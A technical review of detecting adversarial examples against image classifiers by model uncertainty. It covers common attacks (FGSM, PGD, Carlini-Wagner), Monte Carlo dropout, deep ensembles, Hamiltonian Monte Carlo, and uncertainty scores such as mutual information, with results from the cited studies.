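# Detecting Adversarial Examples by Model Uncertainty

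## Adversarial examples and the idea of catching them by uncertainty

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier assign it the wrong class. Most of the research is on neural networks that classify images, and the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. One family of defences uses model uncertainty to detect these inputs. The detector compares several predictions for the same input, either from random variants of one network or from several separately trained networks. It flags the input when the predictions disagree, but does not correct the classification.

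The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image $x$ and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ output some other class $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixels, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its valid range. The search succeeded for every image tested, on networks for handwritten digits and networks for photographs. The direction of the change mattered much more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

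### Distance limits and the common attacks

Researchers usually measure how slight a change to an image is in one of two ways. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes, and it can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of $\epsilon$ lets an attacker change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used an $\epsilon$ of at most 16 on photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, because people see such changes as faint noise or not at all. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) acknowledges that neither distance matches human perception exactly. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the model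 should predict, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

A few attacks recur throughout the literature on detection. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computes the gradient of the training loss $J$ with respect to the input and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

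$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct class. Their explanation for why so small a step suffices is that networks behave almost linearly. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, a change of $\epsilon$ per input can shift its output by $\epsilon m n$, and in an image $n$ is large.

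A single FGSM step takes little compute, but it understates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also notes in its review of attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues therefore applies FGSM many times with a small step and clips the image after each step so that it stays within $\epsilon$ of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from random starting points inside the permitted region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this form of PGD standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard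 benchmark attack.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) treats the search as an optimisation problem with two terms, one for the distance and one for the error. In its $L_2$ version, as Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write it, the attacker minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

where $Z$ denotes the logits (the network's raw class scores), $t$ is the target class, and a search over $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The constant $\kappa$ matters a good deal for detection. At $\kappa = 0$ the altered image only just counts as the target class; a larger $\kappa$ forces the target's score further ahead of all the others.

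### Why one network's confidence does not reveal them

A detector that flags low-probability predictions fails because the attack manipulates those same probabilities. Class probabilities sum to one, so an attacker who raises the probability of a wrong class, or lowers that of the right one until another overtakes it, tends to end with most of the probability on one class, which looks like certainty. Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ (on pixels scaled from 0 to 1) to MNIST digits. Their network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the network on adversarial examples cut the error rate to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

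Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, fine-tuned a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, then compared the entropy of its output on attacked and ordinary images. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, so it would be higher for attacked images if the network were less confident on them. Under BIM with $\epsilon = 5$, the attacked image had the higher entropy in only about 32% of random pairs of one attacked and one ordinary image, so by this measure the network was usually more confident on the attacked images.

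Some networks, however, do lose confidence under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a shallow radial basis function network, which gives a class high probability only near a learned centre point. FGSM made it err on 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence on those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Such networks generalise too poorly to replace ordinary ones. Uncertainty-based detection is meant to provide the same warning that low confidence gives here, but for a network that is also accurate.

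### A distribution over weights, and two kinds of uncertainty

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the network's weights. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well, and nothing obliges them to agree on an input that resembles none of the data. The Bayesian view keeps all of them. It treats the weights $\omega$ as a random variable with a prior distribution $p(\omega)$, which the training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn into a posterior distribution $p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})$ that favours the settings under which the data are likely. The prediction for an input $x$ is an average over this posterior:

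$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\omega \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \omega_i)$$

The integral is intractable for a deep network, so in practice one draws $T$ parameter settings from an approximate posterior, runs the input through the network with each, and averages the outputs. The spread among the $T$ outputs provides information that a single network cannot.

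The spread of predictions across weight settings helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves. A model trained on a million fair coin tosses should still give heads a probability of one half, and another million tosses will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. If a network trained only on cats and dogs receives a photograph of a kettle, some weight settings may confidently predict "cat" and others "dog", because no training image determined the answer. The averaged prediction could be fifty-fifty in both cases, but every setting predicts fifty-fifty for the coin, while the settings disagree about the kettle. Mutual information, the score that Smith and Gal favour, measures this disagreement and excludes the uncertainty that all settings share. A detector needs that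 distinction because a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous without being an attack.

### The off-manifold hypothesis

Model uncertainty can reveal adversarial examples only if it is higher for them than for natural images. The reason to expect this is a hypothesis about geometry. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but almost all combinations of pixel values look like static. Natural images are thought to occupy a thin, curved region of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. Training constrains the network's predictions on and near the manifold, but elsewhere the network extrapolates. According to the hypothesis, adversarial examples lie off the manifold, where weight settings that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions. Smith and Gal add that model uncertainty can substitute for distance to the manifold, which is hard to measure directly because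 pixel distance is a poor guide to visual similarity and density models scale badly to large images.

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) gives an intuitive argument that adversarial images lie off the data manifold. Moving along the manifold can change what an image shows, turning one object into another. An adversarial change leaves the content alone, so it must push the image off the manifold. The conclusion does not strictly follow, since a short move along the manifold might also leave the content unchanged and still cross a misplaced decision boundary.

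Measurements on simple images favour the hypothesis. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) projected adversarial examples back onto the manifold of EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The projection was almost always the original test image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at right angles. This is probably partly because so many dimensions lead off the manifold, a point stressed in earlier geometric work that *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites.

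Other evidence suggests that adversarial examples need not leave the data manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) constructed attacks that stay approximately on the manifold, and these succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. They are only approximately on it because the true manifold of natural images is unknown, so researchers have to use a learned or linear approximation. Some researchers have therefore turned to artificial data whose manifold is known. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) drew its data from spheres and kept the attack on the manifold by rescaling the attacked point to its original length after every step. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), which also proposes artificial datasets for this purpose, notes that defences built on the off-manifold hypothesis have a poor record. For detection, the safest reading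 is that common attacks mostly leave the manifold, at least on simple images, but that an attacker does not have to. Errors on the manifold give an uncertainty detector much less signal.

### Where an attacked image can land

An image that leaves the manifold does not necessarily cause disagreement. Feinman and colleagues distinguish three positions an attacked image can take relative to the region of the class that the network wrongly assigns to it.

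An adversarial image may cross the decision boundary (the surface on which the network's answer changes) yet lie far from any real example of the wrong class. In principle, variants of the network should disagree strongly about such an image, since no data constrain their answers, but practical approximations can miss this uncertainty. Smith and Gal mapped the uncertainty of a network whose variants were produced by dropout (randomly switching off units), and found nonsense images that it classified with high confidence. For images far from the training data, Feinman and colleagues instead estimate how densely the training examples of the predicted class lie around the image.

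The image may instead lie near both the wrong class's region and the boundary. Density is less useful here, because real examples are close by. Disagreement should work well, since slightly different weight settings will place the boundary on different sides of the image.

Feinman and colleagues say that detection is very difficult when an adversarial image lies in a pocket, a spot close to the wrong class's region but far from the boundary. Small shifts of the boundary do not reach the image, so the variants all give the same wrong answer. The density estimate is also high, because many real examples are nearby.

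An attacker can partly control whether uncertainty rises. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of BIM on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they stopped the attack as soon as the network misclassified the image, dropout uncertainty was higher than on the original image in 83.4% of cases. When they let the attack run well past the decision boundary, uncertainty rose in only 4.0%. For this second version, the density estimate fell in 98.8% of cases, which suggests that most of the images probably lay away from real examples of the wrong class rather than in a pocket among them. Dropout uncertainty still failed to flag them.

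Replacing dropout with separately trained networks does not clearly remove the difficulty, because an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. The rate varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues measured 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other between two similar MNIST networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. They also used FGSM to attack an ensemble that averaged twelve separately trained networks. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of images when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one. These figures are a reason for caution about using ensembles as detectors, but they do not show that such detectors fail, because the error rate of the averaged answer does not measure how much the networks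 disagreed.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Here, a detector is a score $s(x)$ with a threshold $\tau$, and it flags the input $x$ whenever $s(x) > \tau$. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering $\tau$ raises both. In a 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner reported a poor trade-off for two detectors that used a trained network to recognise adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, these detectors could catch 70% of adversarial images only by also flagging 40% of harmless ones.

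Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible $\tau$ gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect detector has a ROC-AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The 32 pairs in 100 from the cats and dogs experiment correspond to a ROC-AUC of 0.32, which is worse than guessing. Because the ROC-AUC summarises all thresholds at once, a detector can have a respectable value and still catch few adversarial inputs at any false positive rate an operator would accept.

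A detector's score also depends on which inputs are counted as harmless and which as adversarial. Feinman and colleagues and Smith and Gal both include randomly noised images among the harmless inputs, so that a detector isn't rewarded for reacting to noise of any kind. Including failed attacks among the adversarial inputs also affects the score. FGSM with $\epsilon = 5$ changed the cats and dogs network's answer only 52% of the time, and leaving out the failures raised the ROC-AUC of its entropy from 0.44 to 0.49.

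### What the attacker knows

How well a detector performs depends on what the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner separate three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detection scheme and all its parameters, and can search for an input that both fools the classifier and keeps the detector's score low. This kind of attack, called an adaptive attack, evaded all ten detectors they examined. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection scheme and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute, and expect the resulting input to fool the original too.

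The limited-knowledge test comes last because the other two can make it unnecessary. A detector that misses attacks by someone unaware of it will also miss attacks by someone better informed, and one that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a partly informed one. The limited-knowledge test is therefore worth running only on a detector that stops the unaware attacker but not the fully informed one.

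## Obtaining disagreement from dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks

Dropout takes less computation than other ways of getting several predictions for the same input. It was originally developed to reduce overfitting. At every training step, the network randomly switches off some of its units, so that no unit can rely too heavily on the others. Practitioners normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time, so that repeated runs on the same input can give different predictions.

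### Monte Carlo dropout

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the network with dropout. The dropout rate, often 0.5, is the probability of switching off any given unit.
2. Leave dropout on and run the input through the trained network. A random mask of zeros and ones determines which units take part in this forward pass.
3. Repeat with a fresh mask each time, until there are $T$ sets of class probabilities.
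4. Average the $T$ sets to get the predicted class, and compute the detector's score from the spread among them.

Papers differ in where they put dropout. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, describe the full version, with dropout before every layer of weights. Smith and Gal took a network already trained on a large photograph collection, replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new fully connected layer, and left the earlier layers deterministic. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, also used a single dropout layer, with a rate of 0.5, just before the final layer of a CIFAR-10 network. That layer receives 512 features, so each pass scores the classes from a different random half of them.

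The number of passes, $T$, also varies. Feinman and colleagues used 50, Carlini and Wagner used 30, and Smith and Gal used 20. Carlini and Wagner found that using more than 20 made little difference, which is consistent with the random error of an average shrinking as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Going from 20 passes to 50 takes 2.5 times the compute but removes only about 37% of that error.

If dropout runs through the whole network, $T$ passes take $T$ times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. If it appears only near the output, the deterministic layers need to run only once, and repeating the small random part adds very little computation. But the predictions from different masks can then differ only in how they weigh a fixed set of features. If an attack has already made those features resemble the wrong class, every prediction depends on the same corrupted features. More dropout is not necessarily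 better, however. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018), a companion study by the same two researchers, put dropout before every convolution. Strong attacks fooled this network more readily than the earlier one with dropout only near the output, although the two architectures also differed.

The dropout rate also matters, because a very low rate produces almost identical passes and a very high one damages the predictions. Smith and Gal found that averaging over masks made their cats and dogs classifier less accurate than running it once without dropout, and they suspected their rate was too high.

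In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) used three general-purpose search methods to choose the dropout rates and widths of two hidden layers, which sat on top of features from a pre-trained network. On cats and dogs with one set of features, the searches chose quite different pairs of rates (0.13 and 0.24, 0.15 and 0.44, and 0.24 and 0.42). All three raised the share of predictions that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, from 94.75% to between 96.12% and 96.62%. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, also improved slightly.

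Asgharnezhad and colleagues obtained these results on clean data and did not test any attacks. Their training loss is also a concern for a detector. They want high entropy on wrong predictions and low entropy on right ones, but the formula they print penalises entropy on every training image. It could therefore teach the network to be less uncertain in general, including on inputs that a detector should flag.

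### Why dropout describes one mode of the posterior

Monte Carlo dropout has a Bayesian justification. Variational inference replaces the intractable posterior over weights, $p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})$, with a simpler distribution $q_\theta(\omega)$ and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to bring the two as close together as possible. Dropout supplies one such simple distribution. If $\mathbf{M}_l$ is the trained weight matrix of layer $l$, a random draw from $q_\theta$ is

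$$\mathbf{W}_l = \mathbf{M}_l \cdot \operatorname{diag}(\mathbf{z}_l)$$

where every entry of $\mathbf{z}_l$ is randomly 0 or 1. Each dropout mask is thus one sample of the weights, and the trained matrices are the parameters $\theta$.

To fit $q_\theta$, variational inference maximises

$$\int q_\theta(\omega) \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \omega)\, d\omega \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(\omega) \,\|\, p(\omega)\big)$$

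The first term rewards weight samples that explain the training data. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $q_\theta$ is from the prior and keeps the two close. In a dropout network, ordinary training with random masks estimates the first term, and the usual penalty on large weights approximates the second. Training a network with dropout and a weight penalty therefore already performs the variational inference, so the network can provide uncertainty estimates without retraining.

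The approximation tends to understate uncertainty, however. Maximising this objective is equivalent to minimising the divergence between $q_\theta$ and the true posterior, in the direction

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\left[\log \frac{q_\theta(\omega)}{p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})}\right]$$

The average is taken only over weights that $q_\theta$ proposes, so $q_\theta$ is penalized severely for proposing weights that the posterior rules out, but not directly for ignoring a region of good weights. The posterior of a neural network can have many separate peaks, or modes, each a cluster of weight settings that fit the data in its own way. A simple $q_\theta$ usually settles on one of them. Smith and Gal add that the dropout distribution may be too crude to represent several modes, whatever the objective. Sampling dropout masks therefore measures how much variants of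 the network disagree around one solution, but not how much that solution disagrees with those in other modes.

Li and Gal tried to repair this by changing the training loss. They run each training example through the network with $K$ different masks $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_K$ and, apart from the weight penalty, minimise

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha} \log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, \omega_k)^{\alpha}$$

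As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary dropout loss, which penalises each mask separately for its mistakes. At $\alpha = 1$, the loss depends only on the average probability that the masks assign to the correct class. If two masks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class, the ordinary loss is about 1.20, but the loss at $\alpha = 1$ is only 0.69, so training puts less pressure on the masks to agree. However, each training step needs several forward passes; Li and Gal mostly used ten. On clean MNIST digits, values of $\alpha$ above zero helped a fully connected network, but in a convolutional network the ordinary loss did as well as $\alpha = 0.5$ and better than $\alpha = 1$.

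### Holes in the uncertainty

Smith and Gal found the nonsense images that a dropout network classified with confidence by mapping the network's uncertainty. They trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Theirs used two numbers for each MNIST digit, so every point on a plane corresponded to an image. They decoded points across the plane, passed the resulting images to a dropout classifier, and shaded each point by the mutual information among the passes. The map looked reasonable near the real digits. Farther out, where uncertainty should be high everywhere, it had holes where the classifier was wrongly confident. The nonsense images came from these holes, including a shapeless blot that the classifier classified as a 2.

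In their companion study, Gal and Smith used the holes in an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker lays a grid over the plane, measures the classifier's uncertainty at each point, and decodes the confident points that lie farthest from any training digit. The classifier gave 76% of the resulting images a class probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for nonsense images made with FGSM, though the sample was only 15 images. These images are not slightly altered digits, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, but they show that an input can produce low disagreement without resembling the training data.

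As a remedy, Smith and Gal proposed an ensemble of dropout networks. Each network starts from different random weights, so training may take it to a different mode. The detector runs several dropout passes through every network and pools the predictions. Even a small ensemble filled some of the holes on the MNIST map.

Gal and Smith then measured the effect under attack by the momentum iterative method (MIM), a version of BIM that carries part of each step's direction over to the next. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, MIM changed the label of 37% of images for a single dropout network and 26% for an ensemble of four. At 0.175 the rates were 91% and 79%, so the ensemble still misclassified most images. Ensembling was more useful for detection. On photographs of cats and dogs, five dropout networks together detected attacked images with a ROC-AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.63 for one.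 For successful attacks alone, the values were 0.74 and 0.61. Gal and Smith call the attack on the photographs FGSM in their text but MIM in their table, so its strength is unclear.

Smith and Gal caution that pooling gives every network equal weight, which is right only if the posterior consists of many modes of roughly equal probability and training is about equally likely to reach each of them, and neither condition is guaranteed.

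### Deep ensembles and transfer between members

Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, consist of ordinary networks trained separately. The detector compares one prediction from each network, without using dropout at prediction time. The networks usually share an architecture and a training set, but differ because each training run uses its own random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Ray, for example, trained the same network with five different seeds, averaged the class probabilities, and measured disagreement by summing the variance of each class's probability across the five networks.

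The separately trained networks in an ensemble can reach different modes, while a single dropout network rarely covers more than one. Ray's comparison suggests that in practice ensembles may have only a small advantage in detection. The comparison tested how well the methods distinguished CIFAR-10 test images from three kinds of unfamiliar image, none of them adversarial.

| ROC-AUC for detecting | Dropout, 20 passes | Five-network ensemble |
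|---|---|---|
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| Objects from classes outside CIFAR-10 | 0.839 | 0.878 |
| Random noise | 0.905 | 0.893 |
| Average | 0.873 | 0.883 |

The ensemble was clearly better than the dropout network only on unfamiliar objects, which are the most like the training images. Ray scored the dropout network by mutual information and the ensemble by variance, so part of the difference may come from the choice of score. The ensemble also classified more accurately, at 95.3% against 93.0%.

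Adversarial examples are harder for an ensemble to detect, because an example that fools one network can also fool the others. If all five members of an ensemble give an attacked image of a cat a 95% probability of being a dog, the average is also 95% and the disagreement is zero. This can happen even when the members start from different weights, because they share training images and an architecture and may rely on the same misleading features.

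Adversarial examples that transfer to a Bayesian network do not always make its weight samples fully agree. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, used FGSM to make adversarial digits against one convolutional network, then showed them to four separately trained Bayesian networks. The attacks transferred easily and accuracy fell, but the Bayesian networks' uncertainty rose with the strength of the attack. Many of the images therefore caused errors without making all of a network's weight samples equally sure of the wrong answer. Rawat and colleagues did not try to keep disagreement low, so this is encouraging evidence only against an attacker unaware of the detector.

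Ensembles of ordinary networks also have holes, which are regions far from the training data where the ensemble is confident. On MNIST, Gal and Smith found that these regions were larger in an ensemble of ordinary networks than in an ensemble of dropout networks. Dropout and separate training seem to complement each other, because dropout produces variation around each solution and separate training supplies several solutions.

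### Early comparisons under attack

Li and Gal attacked three dropout networks, each trained with a different $\alpha$, and an ordinary network. All four had three hidden layers of 1,000 units and classified MNIST digits; the dropout networks used ten passes. Under FGSM, the dropout networks kept more of their accuracy, especially the one trained with $\alpha = 1$. The difference in uncertainty was more striking. With pixel changes of 0.2, all four networks misclassified a digit that was still visibly a 7, but the ordinary network was confident while the dropout networks were very uncertain.

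Li and Gal also ran an iterative attack that tried to turn each of the digits 1 to 9 into a 0, moving each pixel by 0.01 per step. The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps. Where they did become confident, the image looked like a 0, so their answer was arguably no longer a mistake. Over 40 steps, the attack could change a pixel by as much as 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large change. Li and Gal presented the experiment as a demonstration of their uncertainty estimates and warned that adversarial inputs needed much more research.

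Rawat and colleagues compared four Bayesian approximations to see whether the choice makes a difference: Monte Carlo dropout; Bayes by Backprop and probabilistic backpropagation, which both give every weight its own Gaussian distribution; and variational matrix Gaussian, which also models correlations between the weights in a layer. They drew 100 weight samples for each prediction and adapted FGSM to the random networks by computing its gradient from 100 samples too. As the attack grew stronger, all four networks quickly lost accuracy and their uncertainty rose.

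Rawat and colleagues also found that uncertainty responded to random noise in much the same way as to adversarial changes. They took this as a sign that the networks treat both as departures from the training data, which supports the off-manifold hypothesis. A detector based on uncertainty may therefore flag a grainy but harmless image as adversarial. However, not every kind of noise raised the uncertainty. Probabilistic backpropagation was highly confident about two sets of meaningless images whose pixel statistics matched those of MNIST.

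These studies showed that disagreement often rises under simple attacks on MNIST, but neither used it to build a detector with measured error rates. FGSM is also an easy test, because a single step seldom moves an image far past the decision boundary, which is where Feinman and colleagues found that dropout uncertainty failed.

### Conditions under which no adversarial examples exist

If better approximations give better detection, a perfect Bayesian network might have no adversarial examples. Gal and Smith proved a theorem to this effect. They consider a classifier with two classes whose output $p(x)$, the probability of class 1, changes continuously with the input. A prediction is confident if $p(x)$ is above $1-\epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a probability such as 0.1, not the size of an attack. Their definition of adversarial examples covers confident predictions far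 from the training data and small changes that turn one confident prediction into a different one.

The theorem needs two conditions.

- **Invariance.** The model gives the correct label, with full confidence, to every training point and to every version of it that should keep the same label, such as a shifted copy of a digit.
- **Uncertainty that rises fast enough.** Around each of these points there is a small ball in which the prediction stays confident and unchanged. Everywhere outside these balls, the mutual information exceeds $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is about 0.47 bits.

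The proof uses continuity to show that the balls exist. The output is exactly 0 or 1 at the centre of each ball, so it must stay within $\epsilon$ of that value for some distance around the centre. The model therefore classifies any input inside a ball correctly. For an input outside all the balls, the second condition makes the mutual information greater than $H(\epsilon)$. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so that entropy is also greater than $H(\epsilon)$, and $p(x)$ must lie between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. The model is not confident about such an input, so the input cannot be adversarial. The proof also assumes that no training point carries both labels, though Gal and Smith say that this assumption can be relaxed and that the result extends to more than two classes.

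The second condition already contains much of the conclusion, since it rules out confidence everywhere except near known points. The first condition keeps the result from being trivial, because a model could otherwise satisfy the second by rejecting everything except its training images. Gal and Smith illustrate this with the artificial data from *Adversarial Spheres*, where two concentric spheres form the two classes. A Bayesian network with no built-in symmetry would avoid adversarial examples on the spheres, but only by being uncertain at nearly every point outside its training set. If the network's output does not change under rotation, one training point from each sphere is enough for it to classify every point on both.

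### Testing the theorem with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The theorem assumes that such a network exists but does not prove it. To get close to this ideal, Gal and Smith used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples weights from the posterior itself instead of from a simpler approximation. Researchers regard HMC as the most faithful method available for small Bayesian networks, but it is too slow for large ones.

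They also needed images whose probability they could calculate. They placed a small Gaussian at the position of each image of a 0, 1 or 4 in an autoencoder's latent space, then decoded 5,000 random points from the resulting distribution. FGSM made these artificial digits less probable, often without visibly changing them. The HMC network's mutual information was higher for less probable images, as an uncertainty detector requires.

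Gal and Smith then used MIM to attack the HMC network and an ordinary network, and compared the results with those of random noise of the same size.

| Largest pixel change | Network | Labels changed by MIM | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

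MIM did only slightly better than noise against the HMC network. At the larger perturbation size, it fooled the ordinary network almost every time and left it nearly certain of its wrong answers, while the HMC network became more uncertain. The HMC network was also much more sensitive to noise, so some of its apparent resistance to MIM reflects a high noise baseline. The attack may have been weaker than it could be because it computed each gradient from a single new weight sample. Averaging over many samples, as Rawat and colleagues did, would have given it a steadier direction, although MIM's momentum partly compensates.

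Practical networks fall short of both conditions. Nobody can list all the changes that preserve the content of a natural photograph, let alone build them all into an architecture. Gal and Smith consider this the smaller problem, because good accuracy on new images suggests that existing networks have learned many of the relevant invariances. They see the main difficulty as approximate inference, which does not raise uncertainty fast enough away from the data, as the holes in dropout show. This is especially hard with adversarial images because they lie very close to real ones, so uncertainty has to rise within a short distance of an image that the network should still classify with confidence.

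### Choosing a source of disagreement

Monte Carlo dropout is the natural starting point for a network already trained with dropout, since it requires no retraining. If several training runs are feasible, the limited evidence available supports using an ensemble with dropout kept on in every member. The table uses 20 passes for dropout and five members for an ensemble.

| Method | Training | Cost per input | Quality of disagreement |
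|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | None extra if the network already has dropout; otherwise retrain all or only the last layers | 20 passes, or little more than one if only the last layers are random | Covers one mode; confident holes far from the data |
| Dropout with Li and Gal's loss | Retrain, with about ten passes per training step | As for Monte Carlo dropout | More uncertain than an ordinary network under simple attacks on MNIST; uneven gains over the standard dropout loss on clean digits |
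| Deep ensemble | Five full training runs | Five passes, and storage for five networks | Can cover several modes; larger holes on MNIST than an ensemble of dropout networks |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | Five full training runs with dropout | 100 passes, and storage for five networks | Fewer holes; ROC-AUC of 0.77 against 0.63 for one network on cats and dogs |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | A long sampling run, impractical for large networks | One pass per weight sample | No comparable holes on MNIST; tested only on small problems |

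## Scoring disagreement with entropy, variance and mutual information

A detector has $T$ lists of class probabilities for each input and must reduce them to a single score. Smith and Gal point out that early studies used different scores: Li and Gal used expected entropy, Rawat and colleagues used mutual information, and Feinman and colleagues used the variance of the passes. The choice matters because two inputs with the same score on one measure can have quite different scores on another.

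### The five scores

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that pass $i$ gives to class $j$, out of $C$ classes, and let $\bar p_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_{ij}$ be the average over the $T$ passes. For an ensemble, $T$ is the number of members, and the formulas stay the same.

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction and measures total uncertainty:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{C} \bar p_j \ln \bar p_j$$

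It runs from 0, when the average puts everything on one class, to $\ln C$, when it treats all classes alike. Expected entropy reverses the order of the two operations. It takes the entropy of each pass and then averages:

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H(p_i) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{C} p_{ij} \ln p_{ij}$$

This is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which pass to trust, so researchers read it as aleatoric. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

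$$I = H(\bar p) - \bar H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

In the right-hand form, mutual information is the average divergence of the single passes from their mean, so it measures disagreement and is zero only if all the passes are identical. Smith and Gal interpret it as the amount one would learn about the weights from the input's true label. That amount is almost zero if the training data already determine the prediction.

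Softmax variance skips the logarithms and averages the variance of each class's probability:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{C} (p_{ij} - \bar p_j)^2$$

Some studies, including Ray's, sum over the classes instead of averaging, which multiplies every score by $C$ but doesn't change the ranking of inputs. The variation ratio is an even cruder measure. It takes the most probable class from each pass, and if the most common of these classes appears in $n$ of the $T$ passes, the score is $1 - n/T$.

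The logarithms here are natural, so the entropies are in nats. Some of the literature uses bits; one bit is 0.693 nats.

### Three inputs that separate the scores

For example, a two-class classifier might receive three inputs. For an ambiguous input, every pass gives (0.5, 0.5). For a disputed input, half the passes give (0.95, 0.05) and the other half give (0.05, 0.95). For a confidently wrong input, every pass gives (0.99, 0.01) although the second class is correct.

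| Score | Ambiguous | Disputed | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Expected entropy | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Softmax variance | 0 | 0.203 | 0 |
| Variation ratio | Depends on how ties break | 0.5 | 0 |

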